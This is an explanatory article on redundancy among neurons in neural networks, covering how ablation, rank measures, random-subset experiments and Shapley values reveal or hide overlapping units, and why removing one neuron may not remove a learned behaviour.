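# Redundancy among neurons and whether editing one unit removes a learned behaviour

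## What is a neuron, and what does editing one mean?

A neural network computes its output through layers of small numerical units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from earlier in the network, produces one number (its activation), and passes it on through fixed weights. Training sets these weights, and nobody chooses what each neuron does. Researchers have found neurons whose activations track recognisable things, such as snow in a photograph or the article "an" in a sentence. Anyone with a copy of the weights can switch off such a neuron and see what changes. A simple way to try to repair an unwanted behaviour is therefore to find the neuron behind it and remove that neuron. This may change very little, because trained networks often carry the same signal in several neurons. For the same reason, a score that ranks neurons by importance may split the credit among them or give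 them none.

### Neurons, heads and filters

A language model takes a text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this vector. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe it as "a running sum of outputs of all components so far". The sum at the last layer determines the next-token probabilities.

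Two kinds of component, attention heads and feed-forward layers, add to the residual stream. An attention head reads the streams at the current and earlier positions and writes a combination of what it reads, weighted by relevance, into the stream at the current position. Heads are therefore the parts that move information from one word to another. Feed-forward layers (also called "MLP layers") work on one position at a time, and researchers usually call their elements the neurons of a language model.

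*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps in which such a neuron works. Let $x$ be the residual stream at some position.

1. The neuron takes the dot product of $x$ with its own reading vector $r$. The result is large when $x$ points in roughly the direction of $r$.
2. A nonlinear function $g$ turns that result into the activation, $a = g(r \cdot x)$. A common choice for $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero.
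3. The neuron adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is its write vector.

The write vector $w$ stays the same for every input, and the activation only scales it. If $w$ is (2, −1, 0) and the activation is 3, the neuron adds (6, −3, 0); if the activation is 0, it adds nothing. This description comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), where the reading vector is a "key" that matches a pattern and the write vector is the "value" that the neuron adds when the key matches.

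Most current models use a slightly more complicated neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain that neurons in the Llama, Gemma and OLMo models have two reading vectors. The network takes the dot product of the input with each vector, passes one through the nonlinearity, and multiplies the result by the other. The third step is unchanged, but the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so the same neuron adds its write vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others.

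There are a great many of these units. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 14,336 in every layer.

Ferrando and colleagues give the nonlinearity as a reason to treat the single activation as the unit, rather than describing the layer in other coordinates. In a purely linear network, one could rotate the hidden activations, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and get the same output, so no single coordinate would be more meaningful than another. With a nonlinearity that acts on each activation separately, the same rotation would generally change the output. An experiment by Arora and colleagues also supports this choice. They looked for the components that make a verb agree with its subject, both among the activations and among the coordinates of the layer's finished output. The sets they found among the activations were about a hundred times smaller.

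In image networks, the usual unit is a filter, a small learned pattern detector that the network slides across the picture. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a scene classifier whose last layer of filters has 512 of them. Each filter gives one activation per image position, so removing a filter means setting all its activations to zero.

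### Ways of editing a neuron

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a stand-in value. The kinds differ in what that value is.

| Edit | The activation becomes | Same effect through the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Set the write vector to zero |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a reference set of inputs | Set the write vector to zero and add the average write as a constant |
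| Resample ablation | The value it takes on some other input | None, since the value depends on that other input |
| Rescaling by a factor *c* | *c* times its own value | Multiply the write vector by *c* |

The last column follows from the third step above. A neuron contributes only the product $a\,w$, which *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a paper on planting backdoors in AI agents, defines as the neuron's "residual write". This product is zero if either $a$ or $w$ is zero. The write vectors of a layer are the columns of one weight matrix, so engineers can make a permanent edit by zeroing the neuron's column. This is equivalent to setting $a$ to zero only if $a$ is set to zero at every position. Many experiments intervene only at the last token of a prompt, whereas an edited column affects every position of every text the model processes.

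Zero has no special meaning inside the network, so setting a neuron's activation to zero can do harm even if the neuron carried no information about the input. For example, if the activation is near 5 on every input, later layers may have come to rely on that constant contribution. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, made this argument for mean ablation, which keeps the constant part. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) extends the point to resampling, since both methods delete information that varies across the chosen inputs and keep whatever is constant.

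So the choice of inputs matters. Wang and colleagues studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes with "Mary". Averaging over more sentences of that form would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task, so they averaged over sentences with three different names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a similar example for activation patching, which uses values copied from one chosen prompt. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", substituting activations from "The Louvre is in" tests which parts of the model handle the landmark, while substituting activations from an Italian version of the sentence tests which parts handle the language.

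Researchers also use other values to replace a neuron's activation. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose the neuron's most common activation, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists "optimal ablation", which uses the constant that reduces the model's performance least. The choice of replacement can change whether neurons appear to matter. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a group of neurons that mattered under zero ablation but hardly at all under resampling.

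### Measuring what an edit does

A behaviour is a specific regularity in a model's output. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that Llama-3.1-8B follows "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", at a probability of 0.75. When the researchers set six particular neurons to zero, the most likely continuation became "crucial", which breaks the rule.

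A capability is a general ability that the editor wants to keep, measured on tasks other than the target behaviour. Bau and colleagues measured both the target behaviour and a wider capability after removing the 20 filters that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. The classifier's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Its accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. However, an average over 365 classes changes little when a single class is damaged. If the classes count equally, losing one completely lowers the average by at most 0.27 points, so a drop of 0.7 points means that accuracy also fell on some other scenes.

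For language models, researchers often compare the whole list of next-token probabilities before and after an edit. The usual measure is the KL divergence. If $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ the edited one,

$$D_{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

With a vocabulary of two words, "essential" and "crucial", the intact model might give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If an edit changes these to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.85) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.15), or about 0.01. A change to 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.37, and a full reversal to 0.1 and 0.9 gives 1.76. An edit that changes nothing gives zero. The divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. Going from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.51 rather than 0.37.

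KL divergence measures any change in the model's output. If an edit changed the model's prediction from "essential" to "important", the divergence could be large even though the behaviour, putting a vowel after "an", was intact. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to track the gap between the model's scores for two chosen answers instead. That gap is more specific to the behaviour, but it misses damage to everything else.

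A group of neurons is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour, and *sufficient* if keeping it while removing the other neurons in the same layers preserves the behaviour. The 20 ski-resort filters come close to being both, since accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7% after Bau and colleagues removed the other 492 filters in the layer. For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues count a group as necessary if zeroing it produces a divergence of at least 0.7, and as sufficient if keeping only that group produces a divergence of at most 0.2. They also require that removing nearly all the neurons in those layers substantially disrupts the prediction. Without that check, any group would look sufficient in layers that the prediction didn't depend on.

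Sufficiency in this sense is a modest claim, because six neurons that suffice within six layers could not produce a sentence on their own. The attention heads and all the other layers keep running, and Shilov and colleagues also leave in place a few neurons that are important for a large share of prompts.

### Two neurons and a cue

Two versions of a very small network show how a neuron can be necessary for a behaviour but not sufficient, or sufficient but not necessary. In each, neurons A and B both have activation 1 when some cue is present in the input and 0 when it is absent. The behaviour is "fire when the cue is present, and only then". In the "either" version, the output fires if A + B is at least 1, so one active neuron is enough. In the "both" version, the output fires only if A + B is at least 2.

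| Edit, with the cue present | A + B | "Either" version | "Both" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Fires | Fires |
| Remove A, or remove B | 1 | Fires | Silent |
| Remove A and B | 0 | Silent | Silent |
| Halve A | 1.5 | Fires | Silent |
| Halve A and B | 1 | Fires | Silent |

A is sufficient but not necessary in the "either" version, and necessary but not sufficient in the "both" version. An experimenter who looks only at the intact networks cannot tell the versions apart, because A, B and the output behave identically in each.

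Now suppose the experimenter removes one neuron at a time and records the change in output, which gives each neuron's leave-one-out score. In the "either" version both scores are zero, although removing both neurons together eliminates the behaviour. (Shapley values, an averaging scheme from game theory, would divide the credit between them.) Zero-ablating or mean-ablating both neurons eliminates the response to the cue, but the two methods leave different outputs. Zero ablation silences the output. If the cue appears in half of all inputs, each neuron's mean is 0.5, so mean ablation gives a sum of 1 every time and the output fires on every input.

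The opposite test is to start without the cue and switch one neuron on. Setting A to 1 makes the output fire in the "either" version but does nothing in the "both" version, where B is still 0. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how the two tests differ in terms of OR and AND gates. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that tests that break components cannot recover every input of an OR gate, and tests that restore components cannot recover every input of an AND gate. Most methods for finding the components behind a behaviour rely on breaking components, so they are prone to miss neurons that back each other up.

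*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that the standard check on explanations can't single out one explanation of the "either" network. The check removes everything outside a proposed explanation and tests whether the output stays the same. "A does it", "B does it" and "A and B do it" all pass. Preferring the smallest explanation still leaves a tie between A and B, because they are interchangeable. Adding tests that force one neuron to a chosen value leaves "A and B do it" as the only correct explanation.

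Real neurons seldom act as all-or-nothing switches. Chen and colleagues include a third gate, the adder, in which every input contributes to the effect, so removing one weakens the effect without ending it. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise stress that performance usually changes by degrees. The two-neuron network leaves out these partial effects but still shows the main contrast correctly.

### Prediction, use and dependence

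Three questions about a neuron are easy to confuse: whether its activation predicts the behaviour, whether the network uses the neuron to produce the behaviour, and whether the behaviour depends on that neuron alone.

A third neuron, C, could also equal 1 when the cue is present but have a write vector of zero. C would predict the output perfectly, but editing its activation would change nothing, because nothing downstream receives it. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, would predict the output as accurately from C as from A or B. Ferrando and colleagues caution that an accurate probe shows a correlation but gives no evidence that the model uses the information.

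A in the "either" version does better, because it predicts the behaviour and the network uses it, as the experimenter finds by switching A on without the cue. But removing A changes nothing while B remains. In the "both" version, the answer to all three questions is yes for both A and B. "Alone" therefore means only that removing A, with everything else left in place, is enough to end the behaviour. It doesn't mean that A could produce the behaviour without B.

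## How do neurons come to carry the same signal, and how is the overlap measured?

In the "either" network, removing neuron A did no harm because its copy B remained. But the effect of a removal also depends on the outgoing weights, and these can make both neurons necessary even if their activations are always the same.

### Redundant units and prunable units

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) distinguish redundant units from prunable ones. A unit is *redundant* if some linear combination of the other activations in its layer reproduces its activation. A unit is *prunable* if removing it leaves the network's output almost unchanged.

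To prove that neither property implies the other, they construct three wide networks that compute exactly the same function as a narrow one. In the simplest case, the narrow network has a single unit with activation $u$ and outgoing weight $\theta$, so its output is $\theta u$. If $\theta = 2$ and $u = 3$ on some input, the output is 6. Each wide network adds a second unit.

- **Idle copy.** The second unit has the same activation as the first, but an outgoing weight of zero.
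- **Idle stranger.** The second unit has an unrelated activation, say 5 on this input, and again an outgoing weight of zero.
- **Balanced copies.** The second unit is a copy, and the two outgoing weights are $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta + b)$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - b)$ for some large constant $b$. With $b = 100$ they are 51 and −49.

| Network | Activations | Weights | Intact output | Without the first unit | Without the second unit |
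|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle copy | 3, 3 | 2, 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Idle stranger | 3, 5 | 2, 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Balanced copies | 3, 3 | 51, −49 | 153 − 147 = 6 | −147 | 153 |

The idle copy is both redundant and prunable, while the idle stranger is only prunable. The balanced copies are redundant, since each predicts the other perfectly, but removing either one alone moves the output far from 6. Removing both gives 0, which is a much smaller error. So a high correlation between two neurons doesn't show that the network could do without one of them.

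One balanced copy is still superfluous if the other unit's weight can be changed. If an engineer deletes the second unit and changes the first unit's weight from 51 to 51 − 49 = 2, the output is 6 again. Casper and colleagues give a general procedure for this, which keeps a set of non-redundant units and recalculates their outgoing weights. Redundancy therefore indicates how far one could shrink a network by also adjusting the weights that remain. Ablation leaves those weights unchanged, so prunability is the relevant property for predicting its effect.

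A network with balanced copies is possible, but training may never produce weights like 51 and −49. Two copies that each have weight 1 seem more natural, and removing one of them halves the output, from 6 to 3.

Whether a unit can be pruned also depends on which others have already been removed. In the "either" network, either A or B can be pruned, but not both. Casper and colleagues note that finding the largest set of units that can be pruned together is NP-hard, which means no fast general method is known, so they test random sets.

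### What the measures miss

The simplest measure of overlap is the correlation between two neurons' activations over many inputs. Because it compares only two neurons at a time, it can miss overlap spread across a group. For example, if one neuron's activation is the sum of the activations of 100 independent neurons with equal variance, its correlation with each of them is only 0.1, although together they determine it completely.

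A related score compares what neurons respond to. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) assigns each neuron a vector representing its concept, and scores a group of neurons by the average similarity between each neuron and its nearest neighbour. According to the paper, neurons with similar meanings don't necessarily have the same function. A neuron for zebra stripes and one for boarfish stripes are semantically close, but a model that has to tell the two animals apart may need both.

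Matrix rank measures redundancy across a group of neurons. The matrix holds the neurons' activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Its rank is the largest number of linearly independent columns, and the remaining neurons are redundant. For example, the sum neuron and its 100 sources make 101 columns with a rank of 100. Real activations are noisy, so an exact linear relation almost never holds. Researchers therefore use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and count how many directions they need to explain a chosen share of the variance. Casper and colleagues set that share at 95%.

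This brings in a choice of cutoff, and the choice matters a great deal. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, use two measures without a cutoff. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along component $i$,

$$\text{hard rank} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}, \qquad \text{soft rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

In a layer where one direction carries half the variance and 100 others share the other half equally, the exact rank is 101, and 91 components explain 95% of the variance. The soft rank is 20 and the hard rank is about 4. Depending on the measure, this layer has almost no redundancy or is almost entirely redundant. Variance is also a poor guide to importance. Jha and Reagen cite evidence that low-variance directions in pretrained language models can hold critical information. Every version of rank is computed from activations alone, so none distinguishes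 the idle copy from the balanced copies.

Random ablation comes closer to what an editor does. Casper and colleagues switched off growing random shares of a network's units and recorded how many test images kept their predicted label. Their prunability score is the share of units that can be switched off before 20% of the labels change. The score is averaged over random sets of units, so it gives no information about any particular neuron. Like overall accuracy, it can also hide the loss of a behaviour that few test inputs involve.

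An experiment by Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, shows that robustness to ablation can have two quite different causes. They scored each neuron in small image classifiers by its mutual information with the image's class, which is the number of bits by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the class. Then they removed neurons in order of score. They removed many rather than one because removing a single neuron often has a negligible effect in networks with so much spare capacity.

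In one classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, only about 70 of the 250 neurons in the third hidden layer seemed to be active. Removing those 70 disabled the classifier, while removing the rest made almost no difference. In the fourth hidden layer, which had 500 neurons, classification failed only after about the 250 most informative ones were removed, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. Both layers could therefore lose most of their neurons without losing accuracy, the third because most seemed inactive and the fourth because the informative ones carried overlapping information.

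Mutual information captures nonlinear relations, but scoring neurons one at a time goes wrong in two opposite ways. Amjad and colleagues give an example of each. Suppose two classes are equally likely, so knowing the class gives one bit of information.

| Pair of neurons | Information from A alone | From B alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Exclusive or (class 1 if exactly one is active) | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

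Both copies get the top score, although one would be enough. Both neurons in the exclusive-or pair score zero, so a ranking would discard them first, even though together they determine the class. Amjad and colleagues propose splitting a layer's information into a *redundant* part that either neuron supplies, a *unique* part that only one supplies, and a *synergistic* part that appears only when both are known. The copies have one redundant bit, and the exclusive-or pair has one synergistic bit.

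They left this analysis to future work, and it is hard to carry out. Adding two neurons' individual scores and subtracting their joint score gives redundancy minus synergy, so a pair with equal amounts of both scores zero, as if it had neither. Large groups are also difficult, because even 20 on-or-off neurons have more than a million joint states to estimate. Mutual information also doesn't measure a neuron's effect downstream, so neuron C from the earlier example, which predicted the output without influencing it, would get a full score.

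### Overlap grows with width

Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size, and counted the redundant and prunable units in each. They report a gain, the factor by which a count rises when the width doubles. For untrained networks with random weights, they derive an expected gain of 2, which keeps the units' share of the layer the same, so a higher gain points to an effect of training. For example, if 40 of 100 units are redundant and the gain is 2.5, doubling the width gives 100 redundant units out of 200, and the other units increase from 60 to 100. The researchers also found that doubling the width increased the number of non-redundant and non-prunable units, but by less than a factor of two.

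The gain stayed above 2 in all cases except redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in ResNet56 trained on randomly shuffled labels. Inception-v3 was one of two designs that the researchers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In both designs, prunable units grew in number much faster than the network did, while redundant units grew at about the same rate. Redundancy still grew faster than width when the labels were shuffled and the networks could only memorise, so overlap doesn't show that a network has learned anything general.

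Initialisation, the choice of random starting weights, affected how many units were prunable and how many were redundant. The researchers trained versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with three common schemes that differ mainly in how widely the starting weights vary. Schemes that produced more prunable units produced fewer redundant ones. Two networks with the same design and training data could therefore differ in how well they withstand ablation because of how they were initialised. In small networks with 10,000-dimensional inputs, the smallest starting weights produced the most redundancy.

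However, the two counts aren't directly comparable. In convolutional layers, the researchers counted each image position of a filter as a separate unit when measuring prunability, but counted the whole filter as one unit when measuring redundancy.

### Random subsets that do the work of a layer

If overlap is common, a small random subset of a layer's neurons might do nearly as well as the whole layer. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*. In the last hidden layer of wide image classifiers, they set all but a random subset of neurons to zero, without retraining. For CIFAR-10, about 100 of the 512 neurons were enough to classify the training images almost perfectly. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, about 200 of 1,024 were enough.

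A subset of this size is called a *clone*. A linear map from a clone's activations reconstructed the whole layer almost perfectly, and the remaining errors looked like independent noise. The test error in excess of its floor also fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons, so four times as many neurons halve the excess. Error shrinks at the same rate when someone averages repeated measurements. On this account, the extra copies are useful because averaging over them cancels noise.

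In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) took networks already trained on ImageNet, picked random neurons from the second-to-last layer, and trained a linear probe on just those neurons to do a different task. They report that a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons in that layer of ResNet50 (about 410) came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The per-class accuracies they list show a slightly larger gap, averaging about 83% with 20% of the neurons and 89% with all of them.

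The number of neurons that could be removed depended heavily on the task. The table shows the share that could be removed while keeping at least 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37) | CIFAR-100 (100) | Flowers (102) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
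| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

A layer can be highly redundant on average and still have few redundant neurons for a particular distinction. In the same ResNet50 layer, 90% of the neurons appear dispensable for telling cats from lorries, but only 20% for telling flowers apart. Losses also varied within a task. With only 20% of the neurons kept, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95% to 91% for frogs but from 80% to 69% for cats.

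These results are weaker evidence about ablation than those of Doimo and colleagues, because Nanda and colleagues trained a new probe for every subset. Even with the balanced copies, a new probe would compensate for the loss of one by learning a weight of 2 for the other. The experiment shows that the information is present in many places, but not how well the original network would perform without the discarded neurons.

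### Measurements in language models

More recently, Jha and Reagen looked for the same overlap in language models. They trained small Llama-style models, with 70 to 250 million parameters, and varied the width of the feed-forward layers. In the largest model, widening each layer from 768 to 6,144 neurons raised the typical soft rank roughly in proportion, from 221 to 1,777, but raised the hard rank only from 20 to 80. They conclude that extra width mostly adds directions with little variance, while the number of dominant directions stops growing early. The data on the dominant directions are noisy. The hard rank was only 23 at a width of 4,608, and for two of the three model sizes the confidence interval on its growth rate includes zero. They also didn't remove any neurons, so we can't tell from the ranks how many the models could lose.

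*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) studied a larger model, covering all 352,256 feed-forward neurons of Llama2-7B. The researchers ranked the neurons by how well each one indicated a language skill, then trained probes on successive groups of 64. Accuracy fell only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest-ranked groups beat a random baseline. The signal is therefore spread widely, although probes can't show which of these neurons the model uses. Shilov and colleagues directly tested how a model uses the six neurons behind the "an" rule, and found that they contribute unequally but are partly interchangeable.

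Several other studies examine embeddings, the vectors that represent a word or a whole text. The same question about redundancy applies to their coordinates, although these aren't feed-forward neurons. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) deleted random coordinates from the outputs of six text encoders. Deleting up to half of them reduced performance by less than 10% across 26 tasks, and the researchers argue that poor use of the available space doesn't explain this result.

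The effect of removing dimensions also depends on the task. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) compressed the embeddings of the gte-Qwen2 model and found almost no loss in classification, clustering and similarity judgements down to 256 dimensions, but retrieval (finding the right document for a query) was already worse at 1,024. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) likewise reports that cuts affect classification least and that retrieval is among the most sensitive tasks. Retrieval may depend on fine distinctions between texts, whereas sorting them into a few classes needs only coarse ones.

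*Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) puts the redundancy of token embeddings at 90% to 98% in the Pythia models, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. This figure needs careful interpretation because it compares the number of coordinates with the *intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of independent ways in which a point can move within the data. If the data lie on a curved surface, the intrinsic dimension can be far smaller than the rank. For example, a point on a spiral staircase's handrail can move only forwards or backwards, so the handrail's intrinsic dimension is 1, yet none of the point's three coordinates is a linear combination of the other two. Doimo and colleagues found the same gap in the last layer of their CIFAR-10 network, which had an intrinsic dimension of 12, although a random subset needed about 100 neurons to stand in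 for the whole layer.

### Why training produces overlap

Neurons come to carry the same signal partly because of how they are trained. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight according to its effect on the error. If two neurons have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they get the same change at every step and remain copies. Random starting weights make the neurons differ, but when those weights are very small, the differences are small too, and what all the neurons learn in common may be much larger. This would fit the high redundancy that Casper and colleagues found with small starting weights, although their experiments did not establish the mechanism.

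Width is the cause with the best experimental support. Casper and colleagues' measurements support it, as does Nanda and colleagues' comparison of ResNet50 versions whose final layer had between 8 and 2,048 neurons. The overlap decreased as the layer shrank, and with 8 neurons a probe needed about 90% of them. But a layer's own width doesn't fully determine the overlap. When Doimo and colleagues widened only the last layer of a narrow network, its test error didn't improve and no clones appeared. When they held the last layer fixed and widened the earlier ones, the overlap appeared. It seems to depend on the whole network's capacity relative to its task. Doimo and colleagues' ImageNet networks still misclassified about 8% of the training images at the greatest width, and showed no clones even with 8,192 neurons in the last layer.

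Doimo and colleagues also found that clones appeared only if training used weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) and continued until the network made no errors on the training set. Casper and colleagues found that weight decay made only a modest difference to their counts. Both results can be right, because the definition of a clone is stricter and requires that any large enough random subset can replace the whole layer. Weight decay also makes the balanced copies an unlikely product of training. The squares of their weights, 51 and −49, add up to 5,002, while two copies with weights of 1 have the same combined effect and their squares add up to only 2.

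Extreme overlap can also be a symptom of failed training. One of Jha and Reagen's 250-million-parameter designs normalises activations after each block instead of before. Widening its feed-forward layers concentrated most of the variance in one or two directions, and the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 27 to over 1,400. Constraining the size of the weights prevented this collapse and brought perplexity down to about 25.

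Dropout is the most intuitive explanation, but the evidence for it is the most mixed. It sets a random share of activations to zero at every training step, so a network that relies on one neuron fails whenever that neuron is zeroed. With a dropout rate of 10%, one neuron is missing 10% of the time, but two copies are both missing only 1% of the time. *Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022) provides some direct support from very small networks. When two-layer networks were trained to imitate a single neuron, their neurons' incoming weights lined up along just two directions with dropout, but not without it. The effect mostly disappears in larger image classifiers. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet50 with dropout rates from 10% to 80% and found almost no change in overlap, and the clones that Doimo and colleagues found formed without dropout.

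The evidence for language models is indirect. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained versions of BERT, an early language model, with and without dropout, then tried to change facts the models had learned. The editing method MEND, which adjusts weights, succeeded somewhat more often on the models without dropout, while ReFT, which adjusts internal activations, worked equally well on both. The researchers suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, but they didn't look for the copies. They also point out that the developers of recent open models such as Llama report no use of dropout, so the overlap in those models probably has other causes.

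## How do Shapley values and SHAP divide credit among overlapping neurons?

When several neurons carry the same signal, a score that ranks them has to divide the credit among them. Leave-one-out scores can give the copies no credit, as in the "either" network. The best-known alternative is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Researchers now use it to divide a model's output among its inputs or neurons.

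### The formula and its axioms

The calculation needs a function $v$ that assigns a number to every subset of neurons. For neurons in a network, $v(S)$ can be the strength of the behaviour when the neurons in $S$ run normally and the experimenter ablates the others. Now suppose that the experimenter ablates all $n$ neurons and then restores them one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of neuron $i$ is the average change in $v$ at the moment of its return:

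$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all neurons, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the neurons in $S$ come back before $i$.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out Shapley's proof that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency.* The scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the whole effect of having the neurons.
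- *Symmetry.* Two neurons get the same score if they make the same difference to every subset that contains neither.
- *Dummy.* A neuron that never makes a difference gets zero.
- *Additivity.* If $v$ is the sum of two functions, each neuron's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

In the two-neuron networks, the neurons can return in only two orders, A first or B first. In the "either" version, the first neuron to return makes the output fire and the second adds nothing. In the "both" version, the first adds nothing because the output fires only when the second returns.

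| Score of A, and also of B | "Either" version | "Both" version |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution when restored first | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution when restored last (leave-one-out) | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, the average of the two | ½ | ½ |

A score of ½ can therefore belong to a spare neuron, whose removal changes nothing, or to an essential one, whose removal ends the behaviour. In *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, Lei You (2026) analyses the "either" case with two identical AI models instead of neurons, and concludes that Shapley values suit sharing rewards but not detecting redundancy. Lei You instead measures the part of a model's behaviour that no fixed mixture of the other models can reproduce, which is zero for an exact copy. This measure wouldn't distinguish spare neurons from essential ones, because A and B are also exact copies in the "both" case, where the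 network needs each of them.

These scores assume zero ablation. With mean ablation and a cue that appears in half of all inputs, the "either" network still fires when A and B are both ablated, so there is no effect to divide and both neurons score zero. In the "both" network they still score ½ each. A neuron's Shapley value therefore has a definite meaning only when the ablation method is specified.

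### Interaction terms

What distinguishes the two networks is how A and B combine, and one extra number measures this:

$$I_{AB} = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\emptyset).$$

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the "either" version and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 in the "both" version. A negative interaction means the neurons can substitute for each other, and a positive one means they depend on each other. If their effects add up, the interaction is zero.

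Shapley's uniqueness proof shows where this information goes. Any $v$ is a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which pays out only when every member of some group is present. Symmetry and efficiency force an equal split of each group's payout among its members. With two neurons, this gives

$$\phi_A = \big[v(A) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2} I_{AB}.$$

The Shapley value adds a neuron's solo effect to half of its interaction with the other neuron. The score is therefore ½ in both versions, calculated as 1 − ½ in the "either" version and 0 + ½ in the "both" version.

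The Shapley–Taylor index, one of the extensions that Sarpong and Commey describe, separates the neurons' individual effects from their joint effect. It assigns 1 to A, 1 to B and −1 to the pair in the "either" network, and 0 to each neuron and 1 to the pair in the "both" network. Each set of numbers still adds up to the total effect of 1.

Exact calculation takes too much computation in a large model. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B contains about 103 million pairs of neurons. Even ordinary Shapley values require measuring every subset of neurons, and each added neuron doubles the number of subsets. Methods that score neurons and filters with Shapley values, such as Neuron Shapley, therefore have to estimate them.

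### A ranking with ten duplicates

Suppose any one of ten duplicate neurons can supply 0.7 of a behaviour, and a separate neuron supplies the other 0.3. A duplicate adds to the behaviour only if it is restored before the other nine, which happens in a tenth of the possible orders. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.7/10 = 0.07.

| | Each duplicate | Separate neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.07 | 0.3 |
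| Leave-one-out score | 0 | 0.3 |
| Loss from removing the whole group | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The separate neuron ranks first, although the duplicates matter more as a group. Two duplicates would each score 0.35 and rank above it, but three would each score 0.23 and rank below it. An editor who removed the ten highest-ranked neurons would still leave 0.7 of the behaviour, because one duplicate would remain.

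Testing neurons in pairs may not reveal the overlap, because the result depends on which other neurons are active. If the experimenter ablates all eleven neurons and restores two duplicates, the interaction is 0.7 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.7, which reveals the overlap. If the experimenter instead removes the same two from the intact network, the interaction is zero because the other eight copies are still running. The Shapley–Taylor index averages the interaction over different sets of active neurons, and assigns 0.7 to each duplicate and −0.14 to each of their 45 pairs.

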